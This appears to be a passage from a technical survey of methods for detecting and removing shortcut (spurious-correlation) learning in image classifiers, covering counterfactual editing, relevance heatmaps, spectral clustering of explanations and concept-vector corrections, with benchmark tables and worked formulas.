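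DISPEL also helps when the data include only a few examples from the minority groups. The small set is then an ordinary group-balanced set, and mixing adds some of the larger set's variety. With 10 labelled examples per group, DISPEL reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% on Waterbirds and 86.6% on CelebA, compared with 81.8% and 72.0% for DFR. With all available examples, its lead was about one point on each dataset. Intermediate values of s worked best, because the classifier keeps the large set's correlation when s is low and fits noise in the few balanced examples when s is high.

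On these benchmarks, Xue and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose s. If the validation data lack the same group as the training data, one cannot measure accuracy on that group, which a good choice of s should raise.

### Adding and removing objects

Editing the image avoids blending two classes. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) introduced a method called SPIRE and tested it mainly on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with every object outlined. A network trained to detect tennis rackets found 86.6% of them in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without. When Plumb and colleagues removed the people from pictures that showed both people and rackets, the prediction changed 63% of the time.

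SPIRE uses the outlines to move pictures between the four groups. Removing the person from a picture with a racket and a person gives a picture with a racket only. Removing the racket instead gives one with a person only, and its label changes to "no racket". Pictures with neither object can receive one of them. Suppose half the pictures show a racket, half show a person, and a share p > 0.5 of the pictures with a person also show a racket. SPIRE then makes each of these four edits with probability

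$$\frac{2p-1}{2p}$$

and adds the results to the original data. Plumb and colleagues give the group sizes for 200 pictures with p = 0.9. The formula also gives the sizes for p = 1, where two groups are empty.

| | p = 0.9, before | p = 0.9, after | p = 1, before | p = 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
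| Neither | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

At p = 0.9, each edit turns 40 of the 90 pictures in a large group into pictures for a small one. Half of the new pictures in each small group come from removing an object and half from adding one. This balance matters because edits leave traces that the network could use as a new shortcut. If SPIRE's only edit were to cover people with grey boxes in pictures that contain rackets, every picture with a grey box would contain a racket. With all four edits, half of the pictures with a removal mark contain a racket, as do half of those with a pasted object.

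Many tasks don't allow this balance. Pasting something onto a photograph of a benign lesion, for instance, can't make the lesion malignant. For such tasks, SPIRE removes the spurious object from every image that has it and adds it to every image that doesn't. This makes the object independent of the class, but the traces of removal are correlated with the class, as the object was before. In Le and colleagues' skin-lesion images, only benign lesions have patches, so only benign lesions would have removal marks.

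Even so, this version worked well in one test, where the task was to tell runways from streets and airplanes were the spurious object. Plumb and colleagues measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. It rose from 48.9% to 83.2% on a distribution where airplanes are equally common in both classes, and fell from 95.0% to 92.8% on the original distribution. When they corrected for 29 pairs of objects at once on the full COCO data, average precision on the balanced distributions rose only from 46.2% to 47.3%.

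Outlining every object takes a lot of work, and the archive of skin lesions has no outlines of the patches. Plumb and colleagues used a simple image-clustering program to find the patches, and balanced average precision rose from 71.0% to 76.4%. They had too few malignant lesions with a patch to test on, so they used edited images for that group, and part of the gain may reflect how well the network handles edits. Editing the embedding instead of the image requires only a label for whether the object is present. On the tennis rackets, this did about as well as editing the images, though neither method raised balanced average precision by much more than a percentage point.

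### Generating images that change the decision

SPIRE requires someone to specify which object to edit, whereas CFKD uses the classifier to find what to change. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes CFKD as a loop that starts with a trained classifier. For each training image, a counterfactual explainer searches for a small, realistic change that makes the classifier predict another class. A teacher then compares the original with the changed image, called a counterfactual, and decides whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the loop adds the counterfactual to the training data with the original label. After going through all the images, the loop retrains the classifier and starts again.

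This can work even when two groups are empty, as in Waterbirds-100%, where every training landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. A classifier that relies on the background will call a waterbird a landbird if the water behind it is replaced with forest. Changing the background is therefore the easiest way to change the decision, so the explainer produces a waterbird in a forest, which belongs to one of the missing groups. The teacher labels it a waterbird. In the same way, landbirds placed on water fill the other missing group.

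In the earlier linear example, the training images had the form (ay, by), where a and b are the sizes of the plumage and background features, and only the sum aw₁ + bw₂ affected the loss. The counterfactual of a waterbird is (a, −b), still with the label +1. To classify both images correctly, the weights now have to satisfy

$$a\,w_1+b\,w_2>0\quad\text{and}\quad a\,w_1-b\,w_2>0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a\,w_1>b\,|w_2|$$

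The plumage has to outweigh the background. The teacher's label settles this, because a teacher who sorted birds by habitat would have given the opposite label.

If a classifier also uses the plumage, some of its counterfactuals will change the bird itself. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which introduced CFKD, adds these to the training data with their new label, but Delzer and Bender discard them because they usually fall into the majority groups, where more examples would increase the imbalance.

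Changing an image just enough to reverse a classifier's decision often produces faint noise that means nothing to a person. To avoid this, the explainer that Bender and colleagues use, called SCE, passes its changes through an image-generating diffusion model to keep them realistic and follows a smoothed copy of the classifier. SCE changes one feature at a time and, for further counterfactuals of the same image, blocks the features it has already changed, so one image can reveal several shortcuts.

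Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with three older explainers on three datasets of 1,000 images each. In the first, the class is the brightness of a square, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. The second uses CelebA portraits, where the class is smiling and the spurious feature is the opacity of a copyright tag. The third uses tissue slides from Camelyon17, where the class is whether the tissue has cancer and the spurious feature is the hospital the slide came from. The table gives average group accuracy.

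| | Squares | Smiling | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 51.1% | 51.4% | 55.3% |
| CFKD with ACE | 51.1% | 79.4% | 55.3% |
| CFKD with DiME | 51.1% | 62.1% | 48.4% |
| CFKD with FastDiME | 88.1% | 60.6% | 50.8% |
| CFKD with SCE | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.7% |

Only SCE helped on all three datasets. On Camelyon17, two of the older explainers made the classifier worse than standard training. The datasets in the table still contain some minority examples. In a separate test on the squares and the portraits, Bender and colleagues removed every minority example, and CFKD still improved the classifier.

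DFR, which had perfect group labels, reached 52.1%, 53.0% and 71.9% on the three datasets. CFKD used no group labels, but its teacher in these experiments was a second network that Bender and colleagues had trained on more data without the artificial correlation. Anyone with such a network could use it as the classifier. The experiments therefore measure how well the classifier learns from its teacher, and in practice the teacher would have to be a person. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker correlation, where the person's answers also improved the classifier. When the teacher answered at random, accuracy fell to chance, so extra images alone do not explain the gains.

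CFKD can also handle features that can't be cut out of an image, such as size. Bender and colleagues classified rat ovarian follicles as primordial or growing. Biologists distinguish them by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are usually larger, and the classifier relied on size. The first counterfactuals changed the follicle's size, and those made after retraining changed the cells. Average group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 83.9%.

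The main drawback of CFKD is the time it takes the teacher, who must judge every counterfactual in each round. Delzer and Bender found CFKD the most consistently effective method in their 2026 comparison, but they note that the number of images grows quickly with the number of classes. Each counterfactual changes an image from one class to one other, so with ten classes, each image has nine possible targets.

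### Which shortcuts the edits have to cover

Randomising the background of every picture does nothing about a watermark. Alavi works out which shortcuts a set of edits has to cover. An edit covers a shortcut if it sets the spurious feature at random, regardless of the class. In his model, there are two equally common classes, and the core feature and each spurious feature agree with the label with a fixed probability r. Given the label, the features are independent of one another. Each one then provides evidence equal to its log-odds, which Alavi calls its salience:

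$$s=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Logistic regression with unlimited data adds up this evidence. A covered shortcut agrees with the label half the time, so its salience is ln 1 = 0 and it has no effect on the decision. For a group in which some shortcuts point to the wrong class, and the core feature to the right one, the margin is

$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{agreeing}}}s_j-\sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{reversed}}}s_j$$

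The classifier gets the group right if and only if M is positive. The worst case is the group with every uncovered shortcut reversed, so all groups are right if and only if

$$s_{\text{core}}>\sum_{\text{uncovered}}s_j$$

Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in 98% of the training data, and three shortcuts agree in 95%, 90% and 80%. The core feature then has a salience of 3.89, and the shortcuts have saliences of 2.94, 2.20 and 1.39. The next table gives the margins of the groups with at least two shortcuts reversed. All other groups have positive margins in every column.

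| Reversed shortcuts | No edits | 80% shortcut covered | 90% shortcut covered | 95% shortcut covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 0.14 | −1.25 | 2.33 | 3.08 |
| 95% and 80% | 1.76 | 3.14 | −0.44 | 4.70 |
| 90% and 80% | 3.25 | 4.64 | 5.45 | 0.31 |
| All three | −2.64 | −1.25 | −0.44 | 0.31 |

Covering one shortcut is enough only if it is the strongest, because the other two then add up to 3.58, less than the core feature's 3.89.

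Covering only the weakest shortcut breaks a group that the classifier previously got right. With the 95% and 90% shortcuts reversed, the classifier without edits is right by a margin of 0.14, and only because the 80% shortcut points to the correct class. Randomising that shortcut removes its contribution of 1.39, so the margin drops to −1.25. Alavi credits Li and colleagues with documenting this Whac-a-Mole effect in 2023. In the model, covering a shortcut breaks a group exactly when the shortcut agrees with the label there and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience.

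Every added cover still raises the lowest margin in its column, from −2.64 to −1.25, −0.44 or 0.31, so worst-group accuracy can't fall. But it may not show the damage either. When the weakest shortcut is covered, worst-group accuracy stays at zero, although two groups are now wrong instead of one. Reporting the accuracy of every group would show the change.

The effect also occurs without edits. On UrbanCars, Alavi measured how far accuracy falls when the background or the second object is reversed. Just Train Twice reduced the drop for the background from 8.3 points to 1.2 but increased the drop for the second object from 10.1 to 16.4.

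### Edits that change the class

An edit can go wrong by changing the core feature. If a program that replaces the background also turns the waterbird into a landbird, and the check on the edits misses it, the image enters the training data with the wrong label. Alavi calls this a false accept. If a share δ of the training images are false accepts, the core feature agrees with the label less often:

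$$p_\delta=p(1-\delta)+(1-p)\delta$$

Here p is its original agreement, 0.98 in the example. The log-odds of p_δ must still exceed the summed salience R of the uncovered shortcuts. Solving for δ gives the largest share that the classifier can tolerate, with σ again the logistic function:

$$\delta^{*}=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

The last column of the table below shows how many edits an auditor must check without finding a false accept to be 95% confident that the true share is below the limit. This column is not from Alavi's paper.

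| Shortcuts covered | R | Tolerated share δ* | Edits to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.58 | 0.7% | 408 |
| 95% and 90% | 1.39 | 19% | 15 |
| All three | 0 | 50% | 5 |

Covering only the strongest shortcut is enough in principle, but it leaves almost no room for error. Alavi audits 50 edits of each type, and finding no mistakes in 50 only shows that the share of edits with mistakes is below 5.8%. When the checks are unreliable, covering a second shortcut is worth the effort.

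Classes of unequal size lower the limit further. It can also fall to zero if training continues until the classifier fits every example and the uncovered shortcuts always agree with the label. In Alavi's simulation of this case, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Apart from its covered features, the false accept looks exactly like a correct example from the worst group, but it has the opposite label. Regularisation restores some tolerance, and so does a single genuine example in which an uncovered shortcut is reversed.

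*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* states that CFKD is, in principle, as robust to a teacher's mistakes as ordinary training is to wrong labels. If Alavi's analysis also applies to counterfactuals, CFKD is this robust only while the core feature comfortably outweighs the remaining shortcuts.

### Exact edits and generated ones

Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn), applies each edit from a list of candidates to held-out images and compares the change in the classifier's score with the change from harmless edits such as flipping or cropping. It then audits a sample of each influential edit, discards the kinds that change the image's class, and retrains the classifier on edited images. It repeats these steps until no candidate has more influence than the harmless edits. In the linear model, randomising a shortcut changes the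 score, on average, by the shortcut's salience, so the procedure finds the strongest shortcuts first.

It uses the score because a prediction may not change when several shortcuts support it. With eight shortcuts in the same images, a test that counted changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs, while a test that used the score found all eight. SPIRE searches for spurious objects by counting changed predictions, so it could miss shortcuts in images that contain several.

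In the cats-and-dogs dataset with four added shortcuts, randomising all four features spreads the 4,000 images of each class over its 16 groups, about 250 in each. PEEL reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animal alone. When only some of the shortcuts were covered, the Whac-a-Mole effect was large. Covering a shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points in groups where that shortcut had agreed with the label and another, uncovered shortcut was reversed.

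The linear model predicted the direction of 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in this experiment, but some of its other predictions failed. It predicted that extending the edits to another reversed shortcut would not affect groups whose reversed shortcuts were already covered, but accuracy on those groups fell by 8.5 points. Alavi explains that the animal is often hard to recognise in these small images and that the shortcuts had helped the network classify such cases correctly. False accepts lowered accuracy gradually, whereas the formula predicts a sharp limit. The theory also assumes that the network represents the core feature, but this network hardly did, and retraining only its last layer on edited images reached just 19.0% accuracy.

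Alavi then added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut and used a network pretrained on ImageNet. Covering the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, covering the watermark raised it to 85.8%, and covering both raised it to 98.2%. Covering only one shortcut lowered accuracy on the group where only the other was reversed, by 3.8 points when the background was covered and 5.7 when the watermark was. Retraining only the last layer reached 95.7%, so the pretraining accounted for most of the difference.

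With only the background covered, 5% false accepts reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the accuracy without any edits. Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10% for this case. After the experiment, he corrected the formula to account for the unequal classes, and the corrected formula gave a tolerance of 3%.

Alavi could make all these edits exactly because he had assembled the images from separate birds, backgrounds and watermarks. Ordinary photographs have no such layers, so for those he used a language model to suggest edits based on the classifier's mistakes and an image generator to make them. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious is a set of dog pictures in which the location is the spurious feature, and its column is for the version with one location per breed.

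| | Waterbirds with watermark | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% |
| Exact edits | 98.0% | 93.5% | 94.1% | not possible | not possible |
| Generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% |
| Group DRO | 85.6% | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% |
| DFR | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% |

Exact edits outperform both methods that use group labels. Generated edits score 13 to 22 points lower than exact ones, and lower than Group DRO in every column. The exact edits also had an advantage in the search, because the language model only had to choose from the edits that fit each benchmark.

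The generated edits damaged the object at most 0.3% of the time, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. The salience formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If 14% of the edits reverse a background that agrees with the label 95% of the time, agreement falls to 0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 82.4%, and salience falls from 2.94 to 1.54. At 43%, salience falls to 0.25. Salience stays above zero in both cases, so these edits cover the background only partly. Editing only half the images has a similar effect even when the edits are perfect, so Alavi recommends editing every image.

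These results come from one paper. Alavi states that AI tools helped draft the proofs and run the experiments, and that he reviewed their work. He also states that all audits of the edits were automatic.

On CelebA, generated edits did no better than standard training. In one run, the audit rejected the edit that changed a person's gender and kept one that changed beards. In the other two, it kept no edits. Gender affects the whole face, so an editor can't swap it the way it swaps a background. But CelebA contains some blond men, and methods that use group labels on such examples scored more than 40 points higher.

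## Finding a few examples that show the shortcut

Someone who has just trained a classifier usually doesn't know whether it takes a shortcut, or which one. Browsing the training images may turn up a suspicious feature, but a small mark in a corner is easy to miss, and finding one doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. Most search methods therefore start from the trained classifier and work out which parts of each image affected its prediction.

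### Attribution heatmaps

An attribution heatmap assigns every pixel a number for its contribution to one prediction and displays the numbers as colours over the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes them by starting from the classifier's score for a class, f(x), and passing it backwards through the network. Each neuron j divides its relevance R_j among the neurons i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

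$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j,\qquad \sum_{p}R_p=f(x)$$

If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. No relevance is lost, so the values of all the pixels add up to the score.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed such heatmaps for two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. Both classifiers recognised horses well. One was a neural network, and its heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. The other was an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, and its heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag naming the photograph's source. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's decision. Pasting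 a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

### Containing the feature and relying on it

Cutting out the tag hardly affected the neural network. The tagged horse pictures contain the spurious feature regardless of the model, but only the Fisher vector model relies on it, so under the stricter definition they are spurious-positive examples for that model alone. Reliance can also vary between images, because a large, clearly visible horse may be enough for a correct prediction even with a tag in the corner.

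A heatmap suggests reliance but doesn't prove it. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, cite work showing that a model can be manipulated to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions. Editing the image is a more direct test. Adding a feature is often easier than removing it, since an opaque watermark has destroyed the pixels underneath. If X⁻ is a set of images without the feature and h is a function that adds it, the average change in the model's output is

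$$S=\frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x\in X^-}\lVert f(h(x))-f(x)\rVert$$

A large S means the model responds to the feature. Finding out whether the model relied on the feature in a particular photograph still requires removing the feature from that photograph and comparing the scores.

Many later steps need only examples that contain the feature, without evidence that the model relies on it. DFR and Group DRO use group labels, which record whether the feature is present. The small set that DISPEL mixes into other data also needs no evidence of reliance. Nor does a concept activation vector, the direction in a network's internal representation that separates images with a feature from images without it, though finding that direction also takes images without the feature, preferably from the same class. The 2026 method of Le and colleagues does need such evidence, because it starts from examples on which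 the model relies on the feature.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and most of them may look fine even when the model has learned a shortcut. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, sorts the heatmaps first, usually one class at a time.

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the class and shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes the later steps faster and more stable.
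2. Build a similarity graph in which each heatmap is a point. Delzer and Bender connect each heatmap h_i to its nearest neighbours h_j with the strength below, where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. All other pairs get a strength of zero.

$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

3. Put these strengths in a matrix S, let D be the diagonal matrix of its row sums, and compute the graph Laplacian:

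$$L=I-D^{-1}S$$

4. Take the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues and write them side by side as columns. Row i then describes image i with k numbers, its spectral embedding.
5. Cluster the rows, either with a standard algorithm or by plotting them in two dimensions and drawing the boundaries by hand.
6. Look at some images and heatmaps from each cluster and decide whether the highlighted feature should matter.

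The eigenvectors help because they can show which images belong together. If the graph has m unconnected pieces, L has exactly m eigenvalues of zero, and their eigenvectors can be chosen to be constant on each piece, so all images in a piece have the same coordinates. Real graphs have a few weak links between the pieces, so the first m eigenvalues are small rather than all zero. A jump after the m-th eigenvalue, called an eigengap, suggests m clusters.

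SpRAy found four clusters of horse pictures for the Fisher vector model. The model relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on wooden hurdles and other surroundings in another, and on the source tag in the other two. One of the source-tag clusters contained portrait-format pictures and the other contained landscape-format ones. The shortcut probably split into two clusters because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, and the tag is in a different place in each format.

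SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the borders of non-square images. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence for an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

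With hundreds of classes, inspecting every class's clusters takes too long. Anders and colleagues therefore rank the classes by how well their clusters separate. They compare the spread between clusters with the spread within them, and average the result over several ways of clustering. A high score means a class is worth inspecting first, not that it has a shortcut, because two legitimate ways of recognising an object can also produce well-separated clusters.

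### ExMap, which uses the clusters as group labels

In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) leave out the human inspection. They compute LRP heatmaps for the validation images, cluster the heatmaps of all classes together, and combine each image's cluster with its class to get a pseudo-group label. They then use DFR to retrain the last layer on the same number of images from each pseudo-group, and choose the strength of DFR's penalty by accuracy on the worst pseudo-group. The table gives accuracy on the worst true group. GEORGE clusters the network's internal features instead of heatmaps. The two UrbanCars columns each treat one of that dataset's two shortcuts as the spurious feature.

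| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits | UrbanCars, background | UrbanCars, second object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.8% | 41.1% | 39.6% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| GEORGE with DFR | 91.7% | 83.3% | 71.7% | 69.1% | 76.9% |
| ExMap with DFR | 92.5% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| DFR with true group labels | 92.1% | 86.9% | 74.2% | 77.5% | 84.7% |

The Waterbirds result is little evidence that the clusters helped, because balancing only the classes works as well on that validation set. Balancing only the classes works much less well on the CelebA validation set, so the clusters probably did help there.

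It is less clear whether the groups have to be clusters of heatmaps. ExMap beats GEORGE by about 1 to 2 points when both use DFR. Switching GEORGE from Group DRO to DFR made a much larger difference on CelebA, raising its worst-group accuracy from 53.7% to 83.3%.

Heatmaps had a clearer advantage on the full UrbanCars data, which contains both shortcuts. When the background and the second object both conflicted with the class, accuracy fell below the average by 69.0 points with standard training, 63.4 with GEORGE and 30.7 with ExMap. DFR with labels for both shortcuts reduced this drop to 14.2 points. With labels for the background alone, DFR increased the drop caused by the second object from 14.2 to 29.2 points, whereas ExMap lowered it to 9.9.

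ExMap still needs minority examples in the validation data, because clustering cannot recover a group that has no examples. It also doesn't identify the shortcut, so anyone who wants spurious-positive examples for another method has to inspect the clusters by hand.

### How many images someone has to inspect

Suppose a share p of the images show the feature. The chance of seeing it at least once in n random images is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when

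$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Collecting k examples takes k/p images on average. It is safer to plan for more, because k/p images will contain fewer than k examples roughly half the time.

| Share of images with the feature | For a 95% chance of seeing one | For 25 examples, on average | For a 95% chance of 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2,500 | about 3,400 |
| 5% | 59 | 500 | about 670 |
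| 20% | 14 | 125 | about 165 |
| 50% | 5 | 50 | about 62 |

These numbers hold only if the inspector notices the feature every time it appears. An inspector who misses half of the occurrences of a feature that appears in 1% of images needs 598 images instead of 299 for the same chance of noticing it at least once.

It helps to inspect each class separately. If a dataset has ten classes of equal size and the feature appears in half the images of one class and nowhere else, it appears in 5% of the whole dataset. Finding 25 examples then takes about 500 images from the mixed data but only about 50 from the right class. An inspector who doesn't know which class that is will probably see the feature by looking at five images from each.

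A shortcut feature often appears in a large share of one class. Suppose a share a of one class and a share b of another show the feature. It doesn't help separate the classes if a and b are equal, and learning it barely lowers the average loss if both are tiny. The feature helps a network most when a is large and b is small, and spurious-positive examples are then plentiful and minority examples scarce. Anders and colleagues likewise describe such artefacts as typically occurring in one class or a few, alongside the normal features of that class.

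In one of Delzer and Bender's designs, each class has 500 images, and the feature appears in half of the first class and 2% of the second. Finding 25 examples in the first class takes about 50 images, but the second class contains only 10. Similarly, in Le and colleagues' skin lesion data, 47% of the benign lesions have a patch, so about 54 benign images should include 25 with patches, but patched malignant lesions are rare or missing.

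### Where the search fails

A heatmap shows where the evidence is in an image, so it is most informative when the spurious feature occupies its own region and less informative for a colour cast, which covers the whole image. Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to healthy tissue slides, half of them from each of two hospitals whose images differ in colour. Of the slides that SpRAy assigned to each hospital, 71% and 65% actually came from it, compared with about 50% for guessing. They obtained no usable labels for gender in their CelebA portraits, where it shows in many parts of a face at once. ExMap did improve accuracy on CelebA, but its validation set had 182 blond men, compared with minority groups of 10 images in Delzer and Bender's data. Retraining may also benefit from clusters that match gender only roughly.

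Features that overlap the object cause a related problem. The size of an ovarian follicle and the cell layers that define its class are in the same part of the picture, so a heatmap centred on the follicle doesn't show which one the classifier uses. CFKD's generated images are easier to interpret here because they show the follicle growing or shrinking. SpRAy can also cluster attributions from a deeper layer of the network, where separate channels may respond to size and to cell layers. Delzer and Bender found that the choice of network layer was the most important setting. The last layers worked best for most of their datasets, but an intermediate layer worked better for plain background brightness, and they had to find this by trial and error.

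Even so, SpRAy can be good enough for collecting spurious-positive examples when it is too inaccurate for minority ones. Among the growing follicles, 96.5% of those it labelled large were large, while only 63.4% of those it labelled small were small. (Most growing follicles are large anyway, which makes the first figure easier to achieve.)

The clusters may also form around features other than the shortcut being sought. On the tissue slides, SpRAy grouped a few images by a black bar covering part of the picture, and on the portraits it often grouped people by background colour. These could be shortcuts too, since the bar appeared in only one class, but they hid the features sought by Delzer and Bender. They drew the cluster boundaries by hand because standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels. They also couldn't tell from a heatmap's readability whether it would produce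 good clusters.

Finally, the inspector has to recognise the feature as irrelevant. A source tag obviously has nothing to do with horses, but the cluster of horse pictures with wooden hurdles is harder to judge, and judging a highlighted stain on a tissue slide may take an expert. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that people are often reluctant to check large numbers of examples. Delzer and Bender knew the spurious feature in advance and still needed extensive tuning on some datasets. They doubt that someone without that knowledge would have found the same clusters.

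## Removing the shortcut with a few examples that show it

Suppose someone has found 25 images of benign lesions with a coloured patch, by browsing or with SpRAy. Reweighting these images can't remove the shortcut, because they all show the usual combination of class and patch, and DFR would also need images of malignant lesions with a patch. But comparing the 25 images with images of benign lesions without a patch shows how a patch changes the network's activations. Several methods use this comparison to estimate which part of the network's internal representation encodes the spurious feature, and then suppress that part.

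### A direction for the spurious feature

Let a(x) be the activations of one layer for image x, a vector with one number per unit, and let t be 1 if the image shows the feature and 0 otherwise. The concept activation vector is the covariance of the activations with t, divided by the variance of t:

$$h=\frac{\sum_i (a(x_i)-\bar a)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}=\bar a_1-\bar a_0$$

Here ā and t̄ are means over all the images in the comparison, ā₁ is the mean activation of the images with the feature, and ā₀ is the mean activation of those without it. The second equality holds because t has only two values. If a share p of N images show the feature, the numerator is Np(1 − p)(ā₁ − ā₀) and the denominator is Np(1 − p). The vector therefore points from the mean activation without the feature to the mean activation with it. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) uses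 the numerator alone, which has the same direction.

The images should all come from one class. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 2% of the birds on land. The difference between the average water image and the average land image therefore includes about 84% of the difference between the average waterbird and the average landbird. Suppressing this direction would remove much of what distinguishes the birds. If every image shows a landbird, the birds cancel out on average and only the difference in background remains. Mixing the classes does less harm in Le and colleagues' skin-lesion data, where it brings in 21% of the difference between malignant and benign lesions, but using only benign lesions avoids this.

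So the formula needs images of only one class, some with the feature and some without. The benign lesions in ISIC meet this requirement, as do the non-blond portraits in CelebA, which yield a direction for gender without any images of blond men. In Waterbirds, the comparison has to include a minority group, but 184 images of landbirds on water may be enough. Waterbirds-100% doesn't allow the comparison because neither class appears both with and without the feature.

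Using one class also requires assuming that the feature changes the activations in the same way in both classes. If a patch affects a network differently beside a malignant lesion, a direction computed from benign lesions will miss part of the effect.

Many researchers instead train a linear classifier to separate images with the feature from images without it and use its weights as the vector, but these weights can point in the wrong direction. Suppose a patch raises the activation of unit 1 by 1, and varying brightness adds the same random amount n to units 1 and 2. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the brightness and separates the images perfectly, so a good classifier has weights proportional to (1, −1). But adding a patch changes only unit 1, so the true direction is (1, 0), and its cosine with the classifier's weights is 0.71. The difference of means gives (1, 0) because brightness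 averages out.

Dreyer and colleagues checked this on real networks by adding a feature to test images and measuring how the activations changed. For VGG-16, an image network, directions from the covariance formula had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while those from four kinds of linear classifier stayed below 0.6. On three of the four datasets, heatmaps of the directions looked equally sensible for both approaches, so a convincing heatmap doesn't show that a direction is accurate.

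When a class occurs only with the feature or only without it, edited images can supply the missing comparison. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) made pairs of images that differ only in an added feature, either a green box on synthetic pictures of birds or a light reflection on skin lesions. They compared the resulting directions with the actual change in a ResNet-18's activations.

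| Cosine with the actual change | Green box on birds | Reflection on skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance formula, edited pairs | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Covariance formula, ordinary images | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Classifier weights, edited pairs | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Classifier weights, ordinary images | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Pairs helped, but even they did not give the exact direction. An added object can also hide part of the core feature, as when the green box covers a bird's beak. Bareeva and colleagues rely on many pairs to reduce this effect.

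### Projecting the direction out, or penalising its use

Anders and colleagues used concept vectors to correct networks in a framework called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Its projective form, P-ClArC, needs no training. It changes the activations each time the network classifies an image:

$$a'(x)=a(x)-v\,v^{\top}\big(a(x)-\bar a_0\big)$$

Here v is the concept vector scaled to length one. The term vᵀ(a(x) − ā₀) measures how much more of the feature the image has than the average image without it, and the formula subtracts that amount along v. Suppose a layer has two units, one for the lesion and one for the patch, and the average lesion image without a patch has a patch activation of 0.2. An image with activations (1.5, 3.0) then becomes (1.5, 0.2), and the later layers process it as if it had no patch. A patch-free image with activations (1.5, 0.4) also becomes (1.5, 0.2), so the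 formula removes any useful variation along v from every image.

To remove several spurious features, P-ClArC projects out the subspace that their vectors span. This requires examples of each feature and images that have none of them. Features without a vector remain, just as editing images leaves in place any shortcuts that the edits don't cover.

The augmentive form, A-ClArC, adds the direction to the activations of all images while it retrains the later layers, so that the feature no longer indicates the class. Dreyer and colleagues instead introduced a penalty on the network's sensitivity to the direction, which they call RR-ClArC, for "right reason". If f̃ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, the penalty for image x is

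$$L_{RR}(x)=\big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

The gradient ∇ₐf̃ measures how the output responds to small changes in each activation, and its product with h measures the response to slightly more of the spurious feature. RR-ClArC adds this penalty, multiplied by a strength λ, to the usual loss and retrains the layers after the chosen one. It freezes the earlier layers because changing them would change the direction.

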